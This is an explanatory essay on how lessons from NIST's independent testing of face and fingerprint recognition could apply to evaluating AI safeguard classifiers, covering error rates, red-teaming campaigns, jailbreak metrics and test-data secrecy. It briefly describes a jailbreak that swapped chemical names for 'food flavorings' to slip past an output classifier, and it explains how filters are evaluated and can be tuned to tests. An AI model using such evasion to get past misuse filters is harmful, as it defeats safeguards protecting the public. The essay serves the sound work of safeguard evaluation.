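# What independent testing of AI safeguard classifiers could learn from biometrics

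## What biometric matchers and safeguard classifiers do, and how each goes wrong

Biometric recognition is the automatic comparison of physical traits, most often faces and fingerprints, to establish who a person is. Phones, border gates and police databases use it. A safeguard classifier is a model that scores what people send to an AI system, or what the system produces in reply, for signs of misuse, so that the company running the system can block the exchange or have a person review it. Developers worry most about misuse that helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such classifiers as standard for frontier models, the most capable ones on the market.

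Biometric matchers and safeguard classifiers both turn an input into a score and compare it with a threshold, so both can produce false positives and false negatives. Government laboratories have tested face and fingerprint matchers for decades, but most published error rates for safeguard classifiers come from the companies that built them. A regulator who receives such a rate must decide whether to rely on it. The question here is which features of a test would justify that reliance, and how far experience with biometrics can help answer it.

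### Two samples, a score and a threshold

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides face recognition into two phases, enrollment and recognition. During enrollment, the system takes a photograph, checks its quality, and extracts and stores a compact set of numbers called a template. During recognition, it extracts the same kind of numbers from a new photograph, and a matching function compares the two sets to produce a similarity score. Fingerprint matchers also produce similarity scores, traditionally from the points where ridges end or fork. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that each vendor uses its own scale. Scores from different products therefore cannot be compared directly.

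The operator chooses the threshold. Two photographs of the same person should score above it and photographs of different people below it, but the two sets of scores overlap. Aging and bad lighting lower the scores for photographs of the same person, and twins and other close relatives score higher than unrelated people. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

An accuracy figure is close to meaningless without its threshold, because a stricter threshold can greatly increase the miss rate. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) tested a Microsoft algorithm on a database of 12 million people. The algorithm failed to put the right person at the top of its list in 0.45% of searches. With a threshold strict enough that only one in 1,000 searches for someone absent from the database would return anybody, the miss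 rate rose to 15.8%.

Unlocking a phone is one-to-one verification: the system compares a face with the one record it claims to match. Looking for an unknown face in a database is one-to-many search, or identification, and here the chances of error pile up. If a single comparison of two strangers gives a false match with probability p, a search through N people gives at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p while that product is small. With p at one in a million and 100,000 people enrolled, about one search in ten for an unenrolled person returns somebody. (Some products adjust their scores to counter this.)

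Operators often set the threshold according to how many reviewers they have. In the 2018 report, Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office with 10,000 applications a day and enough reviewers for ten cases an hour, which might aim for false alarms on 2.4% of searches. A detective with a single photograph from a crime scene may use no threshold. The software then returns, say, the 50 closest faces whether or not the suspect is among them, and the result depends on the person who looks through them, who can also make mistakes.

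### Where a safeguard classifier sits

A biometric matcher compares two samples, but a safeguard classifier scores one piece of text against a policy. People decide what the policy restricts, whereas two fingerprints either come from the same finger or do not. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes its policy as a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives explaining high-school chemistry as an example of permitted content and purifying restricted chemicals as an example of restricted content. A language model generates thousands of sample exchanges from these rules, and the developer trains the classifier on them.

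Their system used one classifier to score the user's prompt and another to score the model's answer token by token as it came out (a token is a word or part of one). The second classifier cut the answer off when the score passed the threshold. Attackers got around it by having the model write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemicals, so the answer looked harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed much of this gap with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the prompt.

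They also moved part of the work inside the model. A linear probe is a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes to produce each token. Because the model computes these anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Other classifiers work on whole conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives Claude a short instruction after each of its responses to assess the conversation so far and return the type of harm and a priority score for human review. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) also distinguishes monitors by whether they carry information from one step to the next and whether they judge an AI agent's actions or the content of a conversation.

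The consequences of a flag vary as much as the classifier's placement. The mildest is a second check. In the 2026 Anthropic system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and their combined score leads to refusal in 0.05% of cases, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges are blocked. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing, and the user never notices it. The next most serious consequence is a block. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's servers can refuse outright or stop partway through an answer, while OpenAI's toolkit for building agents leaves the rules to the application's developer, so no single error rate could describe the toolkit. Flags can also lead to human review and action against the user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted and intelligence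 that it shared with the authorities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that monitoring only works if a flag reliably triggers a timely response.

The number of false alarms a developer can accept also depends on how it responds to a flag. Sending a conversation to a reviewer's queue does not interrupt anyone's work, so a developer can accept more false alarms than if it blocked the conversation. Zhang and colleagues report their results at a false positive rate of 1%, twenty times the share of traffic that Anthropic's blocking system refuses.

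### The same two words for opposite errors

For a biometric matcher, the false positive rate is the share of different-person comparisons that it accepts as a match, and the miss rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it rejects. In one-to-many searches, errors are counted per search, so a false positive is a search for an unenrolled person that returns somebody. For a safeguard classifier, the false positive rate is the share of legitimate uses that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful uses that it lets through.

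These definitions look parallel, and they mislead anyone who carries an intuition from one field to the other.

| Setting | A false positive | A miss |
|---|---|---|
| Face or fingerprint lock on a door | lets an intruder in | keeps out someone entitled to enter, who can usually try again |
| Search of a police or visa-fraud database | points to an innocent person | leaves a suspect or a fraud undetected |
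| Safeguard classifier | stops or reports a legitimate user | lets a harmful request through |

A high score opens a biometric lock but makes a safeguard filter block the request. A false positive therefore admits an intruder in the first case and inconveniences a legitimate customer in the second. When a lock vendor advertises one false positive in 100,000, the figure measures security. An AI developer who advertises the same figure has reported how rarely the filter blocks legitimate requests, but not how often attackers get past it.

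The database search is the better comparison for a safeguard classifier, because in both a high score raises an alarm against someone. In their 2019 report, Grother and colleagues list false accusation, detention and deportation as possible results of a false match, whereas most people wrongly flagged by a safeguard classifier are only refused an answer. The difference is smaller when the flag leads to a report to the authorities.

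The same report notes that impostors almost never turn up at some doors, so the only error that matters there in practice is the miss rate, which is how often the matcher fails to recognize a legitimate user. AI developers are in a similar position because nearly all their traffic is presumably legitimate. They can learn a good deal from it about false positives, but very little about misses, which for a classifier are the harmful requests it fails to flag. They have to bring in attackers to measure those.

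### A developer's claim, figure by figure

Anthropic's classifiers are a useful example because the company has published information on both kinds of error. The table compares the 2025 system with its 2026 successor. Red-teamers are people a developer invites to attack its system. Anthropic offered them bounties of up to $15,000 in the first campaign and up to $35,000 in the later ones.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system | Who measured it |
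|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | up by 0.38 percentage points (later version) | 0.05% of all queries | Anthropic, on its own traffic |
| Red-teaming effort | over 3,000 hours, 405 people invited (prototype) | 1,736 hours, about 198,000 attempts | Anthropic, estimating hours from usage logs |
| Jailbreaks found | none that answered all ten test questions (prototype) | one "high-risk vulnerability"; none that answered all eight questions | Anthropic, using language models as graders |

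The 2025 column describes two different systems. The prototype that withstood the red-teamers refused far more legitimate requests than later versions did. The 0.38% comes from one of those later versions, which faced automated tests instead of people. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), discloses this, but a reader who puts "3,000 hours" next to "0.38%" is combining one filter's low miss rate with another's low false positive rate.

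In 2026 both figures do refer to one design. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifier scored live traffic without acting on it. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's public summary of the work, calls this the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. The error matters little, because few of the queries are harmful and the two rates can hardly differ much in absolute terms. The summary's claim that the figure is an 87% drop from the original system needs more caution. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that rate is a little under a third, and two intermediate designs in the same comparison refused less than the final one.

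The jailbreak results depend on several definitions. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions. Judge models, language models that decide whether an answer is harmful, scored each attempt against a checklist, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions was classed as a high-risk vulnerability. One red-teamer found such an attack, after 30 hours. According to the summary, nobody has yet discovered a universal jailbreak, which is true if "universal" means all eight questions. But a footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, and the red-teamer's attack meets that definition.

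To compare the safety of the two systems, the paper reports 0.019 vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries for the rebuilt older design (13 in 695,000) and 0.005 for the new one (1 in 198,000). A single vulnerability is weak evidence that the new system is safer. If both systems were equally weak, the expected number in 198,000 queries would be 3.7, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Even that calculation generously treats every query as an independent trial. The guarded model, the bounty rules and half of the questions also changed between the two campaigns.

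This rate is not a miss rate either, because its denominator includes every draft and abandoned attempt that a red-teamer submitted. The paper comes closer to a miss rate in a test on about 7,000 exchanges recorded during earlier red-teaming. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The paper therefore gives both error rates at the same threshold, as a biometric tester would want. However, the result covers only one component of the system, and the recorded attacks were not aimed at that component.

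Other claims come with even less detail, including some with higher stakes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocks "in over 99% of cases" the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That rate doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks variations of the technique, or how many legitimate users it stops. Zhang and colleagues state that self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, but this figure excludes any misuse that both miss.

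### What an outsider cannot check

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses, and wide variation in how much developers disclose. Anthropic's papers are fairly detailed, but an outsider could still verify little of what they report.

Production traffic is private, so outsiders can't count how many flagged queries were legitimate, look for harmful ones that passed, or see which users were refused. Cunningham and colleagues mention that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If biology questions made up 1% of traffic and drew all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology questions were refused.

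The test questions and checklists are not fully public either, with good reason, since a weapon-maker could use a complete set as a guide to what to ask. But without the full set, outsiders can't tell whether an answer that earns half the points on a checklist gives dangerous help, or whether the judge models scored the answers correctly.

The attackers' skill is also unknown, which makes hours of red-teaming hard to interpret. Bounty hunters found no attack that got the intermediate two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

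An outsider also cannot tell whether the filter the company tested is the one now running, or whether it is running at all. During the 2025 red-teaming, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A larger lapse came to light in August 2026. Citing Anthropic's own risk report, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers had been off for contractors' exchanges over 11 months.

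Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organization FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of the system, but the paper does not give the results of these outside tests.

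## How face and fingerprint recognition came to be tested by outsiders

In the early 1990s, many papers reported programs that recognized more than 95% of faces, usually in databases of fewer than 50 people, according to *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998). Few of these papers used the same photographs, so nobody could tell whose program was better. Over the next 25 years, US government agencies took over testing from developers one task at a time. They started by choosing the photographs and scoring the results, and began running the software themselves in 2006.

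### The FERET tests, 1994 to 1996

The first tests were part of a program called FERET (Face Recognition Technology), which started in September 1993. A Defense Department counterdrug program funded it through DARPA, the department's research agency, and the Army Research Laboratory ran the tests. As Phillips, Rauss and Der explained in *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (1996), FERET also awarded five contracts to develop face recognition algorithms, so it was partly testing work it had paid for. George Mason University took the photographs under another contract. By July 1996 the collection held 14,126 images of 1,199 people. The government gave researchers about a third of the collection to develop their algorithms and kept the rest for testing.

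Developers still ran their own software at their own sites. In the third test, which began in September 1996, they had three days to compare 3,816 images with a set of 3,323 while a tester supervised. The testers had given the files random names and calculated the error rates themselves from the software's scores. Five universities and one company took part.

In 1994, the best fully automatic program ranked the right person first for 78% of photographs, using a database of 317 people. In March 1997, the best program did so for 95%, with 1,196 people in the database. Those photographs came from the same sitting as the ones in the database. On photographs from different sittings, the University of Southern California's program scored 57% or 58%, about the same as two years earlier. A developer that chose its own test photographs could have published only the 95% result.

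### From vendors' machines to NIST's

By 2000 dozens of face recognition products were on sale, and government agencies kept asking the counterdrug program which ones worked. The program, DARPA and the National Institute of Justice paid for that year's Facial Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). NIST designed the test and two Navy centers carried it out, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2000*. Vendors had been quoting excellent figures, but *Facial Recognition Vendor Test 2000* (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2001) called them "virtually useless" without details of the tests behind them.

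The vendors operated their own machines because of a dispute two years earlier, in 1998. Navy staff had tried out one company's system for use at a federal building, operating it themselves and varying the settings. When the company got its machine back, it found the settings from the last trial and complained that the Navy had not tested the product at its best. It offered to repeat the test with its own data and plan, and to write a report that the sponsors could use instead of their own. Blackburn and colleagues concluded that a vendor's representative should run the system under a neutral party's supervision, so that nobody could blame a poor result on the operator.

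Eight vendors signed up for the 2000 test. Four withdrew within three days, one because it considered the test "too unconstrained" for its current product, but one of the four later returned. Of the five remaining vendors, three finished comparing all 13,872 images in the 72 hours allowed. The sponsors considered several ways of including the other two but published the main results without them.

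*Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) describes a test that used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applications. No earlier test had covered more than 1,196 people. Ten companies took their own computers and staff to a naval base at Dahlgren, Virginia. They paid no fee and received no payment. The test had 16 sponsors, including law enforcement, defense and border agencies (Route Fifty, *Who is It?*, 2002), and some of them were likely customers for the technology. NIST put the main results into a report to Congress and recommended using both fingerprints and faces at the border.

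In 2006 NIST began running the software itself. Developers now delivered compiled programs, which NIST ran on servers with no internet connection (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results*, 2009). Developers no longer had to travel or bring hardware, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* lists 22 organizations from ten countries that submitted algorithms. The main analysis covers only the 11 that completed the large-scale tests.

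The tests were still years apart, and a published result could be badly out of date before the next test. *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) compared the best results on the 2002 visa photographs at a threshold that wrongly accepted one in 1,000 comparisons between different people. The miss rate fell from 20% in 2002 to 2.6% in 2006 and 0.3% in 2010. A buyer who relied on the 2002 figure just before the 2006 results came out would have overestimated the best product's miss rate almost eightfold.

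Since 2017, developers have been able to submit one-to-one algorithms to NIST whenever they are ready, which NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* describes as a closer fit with development schedules. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) was the sixteenth edition of a report first published in June 2017. In 2023, NIST split the program into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers the comparison of identities, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers other processing of face images, but left the submission procedures unchanged.

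| Test | Who paid | Who chose the images | Who ran the software | Who published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERET, 1994–1996 | Defense Department | Army Research Laboratory and partners | developers, at their own sites, supervised | Army Research Laboratory, later NIST |
| FRVT 2000 | Defense and Justice Department agencies | the sponsors | vendors, at a Navy site, supervised | the sponsors |
| FRVT 2002 | a group of federal agencies | the organizers, mostly from visa files | vendors, at a naval base, supervised | NIST |
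| FRVT 2006 | homeland security, intelligence and justice agencies | NIST, from university, laboratory and visa photographs | NIST | NIST |
| FRVT and FRTE since 2017 | US government | NIST, largely from federal agencies' files | NIST | NIST |

### Fingerprints

Fingerprint testing followed a similar course. University laboratories organized the Fingerprint Verification Competitions of 2000 and 2002, which gave developers their first common benchmarks, as Phillips and colleagues noted in the 2002 face report. The competitions covered one-to-one matching of single fingers. The Patriot Act required NIST to evaluate fingerprint systems.

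In 2003, NIST tested 34 systems from 18 companies in its Fingerprint Vendor Technology Evaluation, which the Justice Department sponsored. As in the face tests of the time, the companies brought their own equipment, in this case to NIST's campus in Maryland. NIST supplied 393,370 prints from 25,309 people, taken from federal and state files, and published the results. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the best system missed 1.4% of true matches with one finger, 0.4% with two and 0.1% with four or more. The number of fingers therefore mattered to a government designing a border system, and the Department of Homeland Security later drew on NIST's research when it began to collect ten prints from visitors instead of two.

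In the second fingerprint vendor evaluation, which began in 2012, NIST ran the software itself and searched databases of several million people. At thresholds where one search in 1,000 returned a wrong person, the best programs missed about 2% of matches using one index finger and about 0.1% using all ten fingers.

Two other series dealt with templates. In the Proprietary Fingerprint Template tests, NIST runs each vendor's one-to-one matcher on templates in that vendor's own format. The MINEX trials, which began in 2004 with 14 vendors, tested whether one company's matcher could read a standard-format template made by another company's software. No vendor could have tested this alone, because it would have needed its competitors' software. The matchers often could read these templates, with some loss of accuracy compared with the proprietary formats. MINEX later became a qualifying test for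 federal identity cards.

### Five questions about independence

In their paper on the 2006 test, Phillips and colleagues defined an independent evaluation as one run by an institution that has no formal ties to the developers and does not benefit from the results. Applied strictly, this definition counts against FERET, because its sponsor also paid some of the developers. Yet FERET's developers did not choose the photographs or do the scoring, so its results were far more useful than those in the earlier papers. A yes-or-no definition misses such differences, so it is more informative to ask five separate questions: who picks the data, who runs the system, who scores it, who publishes the results, and who pays.

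A developer can improve its result through any part of the test it controls. If it picks the data, it can choose easy cases. If it runs the system, it can adjust the system during the test, and if it scores the results, it can settle doubtful cases in its own favor.

If a developer controls which results are published, testing can be uninformative even when the testers are otherwise independent. Suppose any competent team has an even chance of breaking a filter in the time allowed. If the developer hires five teams that work independently and publishes only the result it likes best, the chance that at least one team fails to break the filter is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. A regulator would learn almost nothing from the published test, even if it was conducted and reported honestly.

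Who pays for testing matters because an evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason to want to be hired again. Government funding doesn't remove every conflict of interest, but the agencies that funded the face recognition tests had good reason to want accurate results, since they might have to use the products.

The data for a safeguard classifier are the harmful requests and jailbreaks that testers send, and the legitimate requests it should allow. The table shows the usual arrangement for each evaluator, but individual projects differ.

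| Evaluator | Picks the data | Runs the system | Scores it | Publishes | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face tests | NIST | NIST | NIST | NIST, naming every developer | US government |
| UK AI Security Institute | the institute | the developer | the institute | the institute in part; developers in system cards | UK government |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | the center | the developer; the center for downloadable models | the center | the center for some models; developers for others | US government |
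| FAR.AI | FAR.AI | the developer; FAR.AI for open models | FAR.AI | FAR.AI or the developer | mostly charitable donors |
| MLCommons | MLCommons | the developer | MLCommons | MLCommons | members, including AI companies |
| Developer-commissioned red teams | the developer sets the targets, the team writes the attacks | the developer | usually the developer | the developer | the developer |

The UK institute is part of the British government's technology department, and the US center is part of NIST, the agency that runs the face tests. Both test closed models by agreement with the companies. FAR.AI is a nonprofit. MLCommons is an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware. Its AILuminate benchmark grades how chat systems answer hazardous prompts, and it keeps some of those prompts secret. Because its members include companies whose products it grades, its independence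 depends more on its rules than on its funding.

These four outside bodies generally choose their own attacks and judge the answers themselves, but they have the least control over running the system. A company that offers its model as an online service keeps the model and the filter on its own servers, so outside testers send requests and see what comes back. This resembles the face tests of 2000 and 2002, except that no supervisor is in the room. Testers can't easily confirm that the filter stayed the same throughout the test, or that the company gave their account the same filter as everyone else's.

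NIST solved this problem for faces by asking developers for their software. That would be harder for some safeguard classifiers, because a probe that reads a model's internal activations cannot work without the model. The developer would have to hand over its most valuable property along with the probe. The US center has tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own servers because the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, were free to download. But a downloaded model comes without any filters the developer uses in its online service. For closed systems, it might be more practical to supervise tests at the developer's site, as in FERET, and record which version of the filter handled each request.

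NIST publishes results for every algorithm it evaluates and names the developer. Results from outside tests of AI safeguards often appear only as a paragraph in the developer's system card, if they are published at all. Anthropic's 2026 paper, for example, left out its outside testers' results.

Some secrecy is legitimate, because publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous. In 2003, Phillips and colleagues were already complaining that most biometric test results stayed private because of security and commercial concerns. An evaluator can still publish how many systems it tested, how long it spent and how often it succeeded, without publishing the attacks.

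### Did outside testing make vendors' claims trustworthy?

The argument that outside testing made biometric vendors' claims reliable, and would do the same for AI filters, assumes that the vendors took part and sold the same product that NIST tested. People who make this argument often also claim that testing improved the products.

NIST described the 39 developers in its 2018 search test as "the bulk of the industry". However, Kaye, in *This little-known facial-recognition accuracy test has big influence*, reported that Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM had not taken part, while Microsoft and the Chinese firm Yitu had participated and done well. Companies that expect a good score have more reason to enter a voluntary test, so its results may make an industry look better than it is.

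Amazon objected that NIST's test accepted a simple computer vision model, whereas Amazon's product, Rekognition, was a larger online service. Privacy SOS pointed out that 99 other vendors, including Microsoft and Toshiba, had managed to package their algorithms for NIST. Amazon offered its own results instead. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*, the company matched photographs from parliamentary websites against a public collection of faces at a 99% confidence setting and found no false positives. This result means little without the miss rate at that setting.

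That reply is persuasive about Amazon's ability to take part, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because an algorithm running alone on a NIST server is not the whole service a customer buys. Outsiders can test an online service without the vendor's help, though. The analytics firm Novetta did so with Rekognition, and Biometric Update's *Novetta whitepaper analyzes Amazon facial recognition service* reported that Rekognition correctly identified about 90% of people in relatively small databases.

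An evaluator could test an AI filter in the same way, through ordinary customer accounts, without giving the company a chance to prepare. But developers generally forbid such attacks without permission and may close the accounts. For a regulator, the best protection against selective participation is a public list of who entered, who declined and who withdrew. The 2000 face test came close by disclosing its withdrawals. With AI, the list would be short because only a few companies make the most capable models, so a single absence would leave a large gap.

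The second assumption, that NIST tested what vendors sold, is weaker. Romine, the head of the responsible NIST laboratory, told Congress in January 2020 that developers submit prototypes, which "are not necessarily available as mature integrable products" (*Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*). The 2000 test had required products on sale in the United States and had published their prices. When NIST began to accept software to run on its own servers, it gained control over the test, but the test became less closely tied to products on the market.

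A good result for a prototype still shows what a company can build, and a customer can require the tested version in the contract. Outside testers of an online AI service attack the actual product rather than a prototype, but the developer can replace the filter the next day. The result would then apply to a filter no longer in use, which is a good reason to repeat tests continuously, as NIST has done with face recognition since 2017.

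It is harder to establish whether testing improved accuracy. Patrick Grother, who led NIST's tests, told Kaye that vendors "generally have no idea" how their algorithms compare with others', so the results gave them information they could not get on their own. In *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (2007), Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues called the government's tests and challenge problems a key factor in the fall in error rates since 1993. They also credited better algorithms and sensors, and an understanding of how to correct for lighting.

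The visa photographs help to separate these causes because the images stayed the same from 2002 to 2010. The miss rate on them fell from 20% to 0.3%, which must be due to better software rather than better cameras. But there was no comparable industry without government tests, so we can't tell how much of that improvement would have happened anyway. NIST credits the tests, but it is judging the value of its own work.

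NIST contributed less to the later gains. In its 2018 search test, face recognition software was 20 times better at finding a matching photograph than it had been four years earlier. Romine attributed the gains since 2013 to deep convolutional neural networks. That technique came from the wider field of machine learning rather than from NIST's tests, which measured the improvement and gave companies a reason to adopt the technique quickly.

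A regulator doesn't need this last claim to be true. A test can make a vendor's figure reliable without improving the product. But the figure must also measure what the regulator needs to know, and independence alone doesn't ensure that. Kaye reported that the researcher Joy Buolamwini called NIST's benchmarks "gold standards for the industry" but criticized the 2018 test for reporting performance in aggregate, which didn't show how the technology might affect different groups of people. NIST published its report on demographic groups a year later.

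## Test data the developer never sees

An independent tester can still publish a misleading error rate if the developer has already seen the test questions. A filter trained on those questions will catch them but may miss many others. NIST guards against this with sequestered data, which the evaluator never releases to developers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, use the term for images that developers cannot use to train their software or test it themselves.

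Other kinds of withheld data give less protection. A held-out split is the part of a dataset that a developer leaves out of training and uses for testing, but the developer owns it, can read every item, and can repeat the test every day. A private leaderboard set belongs to the organizer of a public ranking, who hides the correct answers and sometimes the questions, but often lets entrants submit new versions within days and see their score each time. Evaluators and developers also withhold questions about weapons, because publishing them could help someone build one. Such a set can be secret from the public even though the developer wrote it and knows it well. When a company reports a result on "private" data, a regulator therefore has to find out from whom the data were withheld.

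Even NIST's data do not all meet the strict definition. One set contains 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs that NIST took from the internet. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that this set is not truly sequestered. Developers do not know which pictures it contains, but they may have trained on some of them. A tester who copies jailbreaks from public collections has the same problem, since the developer has probably trained its filter on those collections.

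### How NIST runs a test

The main set in the 2018 search test held 26.6 million police photographs of 12.3 million people. Smaller sets held 3.2 million webcam images and 200,000 side views. NIST still searches databases of that size. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) mentions one of 12 million identities. Large sets let testers measure very small error rates. The lowest miss rate in the 2019 report was 0.038%, from 58 misses in 154,549 searches. At that rate, a test with 500 searches would probably have found no misses.

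Before entering, a developer signs an agreement. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) rules out anonymous entries and commits NIST to publishing all results under the developer's name. The developer can withdraw without a public record only until NIST receives its software, so it cannot quietly withdraw after a bad score.

The developer then delivers its algorithm as a compiled library, a file that computers can run but people cannot easily read. NIST does not receive the source code. NIST fixes the names, inputs and outputs of the functions that the library must contain. For one-to-one matching, *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) specifies functions that load the developer's settings, turn one or more photographs into a template, and compare two templates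 to return a similarity score. The developer decides what the template contains. NIST's program calls the functions and stores the templates, so NIST can run the same photographs through every product without knowing how any of them works.

Before the real test, the developer and NIST both run the software on a small set of sample images, and the outputs should be identical. This step would have prevented the 1998 dispute, in which a company blamed its result on how Navy staff had set up its machine. According to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the sample images do not necessarily resemble the test images, so they reveal little about the test.

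NIST tests developers' software on its own machines. *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) forbids the software to send data to any outside server, file or program. It also forbids the software to keep information from earlier images, because software that did so could adapt to the test photographs during the test. The same input must always produce the same output, which NIST checks. If NIST catches an organization's software trying to contact a server, it stops all tests for that organization, deletes the organization's reports, and may make the violation public.

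NIST's fingerprint tests, run offline and in-house since 2003, have similar rules. The *Proprietary Fingerprint Template III Test Plan and Application Programming Interface* (2025) also addresses a less obvious leak, through error messages. When a library fails, it can return a message to help its developer find the fault, and that message could contain a fingerprint in coded form. NIST therefore withholds any message that contains information about the images, and it treats text that people cannot read directly as sensitive.

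NIST also limits how often a developer can submit software for testing. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) reported that companies had asked for more frequent tests. But according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), each developer can make only one submission every four months to the main face tests. The limit for fingerprints is one every 90 days. NIST sets these limits partly because of computing costs and partly, as Grother and colleagues explain in their answers to developers, to limit how quickly developers can tune their software to the test data.

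### What a score gives away

Developers can tune to data they have never seen, because each score gives them information about it. Suppose a developer builds 20 variants of a filter, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and an evaluator tests them all on the same 500 secret items. Each variant will miss 50 items on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 6.7 items, which is 1.34 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent results falls on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest measured miss rate will be about 10 − 1.87 × 1.34 = 7.5%. If the developer publishes only that result, then even without cheating or seeing the items, it will understate the filter's true miss rate by a quarter.

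Variants of one filter tend to miss the same items, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the best would score about 8.2%. A bigger test also reduces the effect. With 50,000 items, the best of 20 independent variants would score about 9.75%, but an evaluator can't take 50,000 harmful requests from a government archive as NIST does with photographs. Retesting the winning variant on 500 new items is easier, and its expected score there returns to 10%.

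Scores can also guide a developer's changes. Suppose the developer adds a rule that blocks every request mentioning a particular toxin, and the number of misses falls from 50 to 44. It now knows that six of the items it had been missing mention that toxin. It can then try rules for other toxins and drop any that don't change the score, even if real attackers ask about those toxins. After enough rounds, the filter will fit the test much better than it fits actual misuse.

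NIST's rules make both kinds of tuning slow and visible. Developers can submit only once every four months, so entering 20 variants would take more than six years, and NIST would publish every score. By contrast, an evaluator who helps a company repair its filter before launch has to give quick, detailed feedback. That feedback may well make the filter safer, but the evaluator then needs new test items to measure the result. A regulator should ask how many versions the evaluator tested and whether the reported score comes from items that were not used in the repairs.

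### A hosted filter receives the test

NIST can keep its test photographs secret because developers send it their software. With a hosted AI system, the tester has to send each prompt to the developer. The developer can keep a copy, so a prompt is no longer secret after its first use.

A developer can end up training its filter on test prompts without any bad faith. It may store the conversations that its filter flags, have staff review them and train the next filter on them, and test prompts are the kind of text that a filter should flag. The prompts that get past the filter may attract less notice. But a company that knows which account the tester uses can read those too, and it has good reason to, because each one reveals a way to get dangerous help from its product. The public would want the company to close these gaps. Once it has, though, a good score on the same prompts is very weak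 evidence of how the filter would handle new ones.

After one hosted test, the secret set is no more useful than a held-out split, because the developer can rerun it in-house as often as it likes and the evaluator cannot enforce a four-month limit.

Evaluators of AI filters also start with poorer data than biometric evaluators did. Government agencies had archives of visa and arrest photographs that few vendors could match, whereas AI developers hold the records of how people have tried to misuse their systems. An outside tester has to write its own attacks, collect public ones or ask the company for examples, which the company will already have seen.

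### Ways to keep the prompts secret

Evaluators have several possible remedies, and they can combine most of them.

| Remedy | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator runs its own copy | the model, the filter, enough hardware and strong security | whether the copy matches the service that customers use |
| Secure enclave | special hardware, and software that both sides have checked | flaws in the hardware or software |
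| No-logging contract | a promise by the developer, preferably with penalties | whether the developer keeps its promise |
| Single-use items | a large and steady supply of items | how to compare scores from different items |
| Freshly written items | experts who write new attacks after the developer has frozen the filter | whether the new items are as hard as the old ones |

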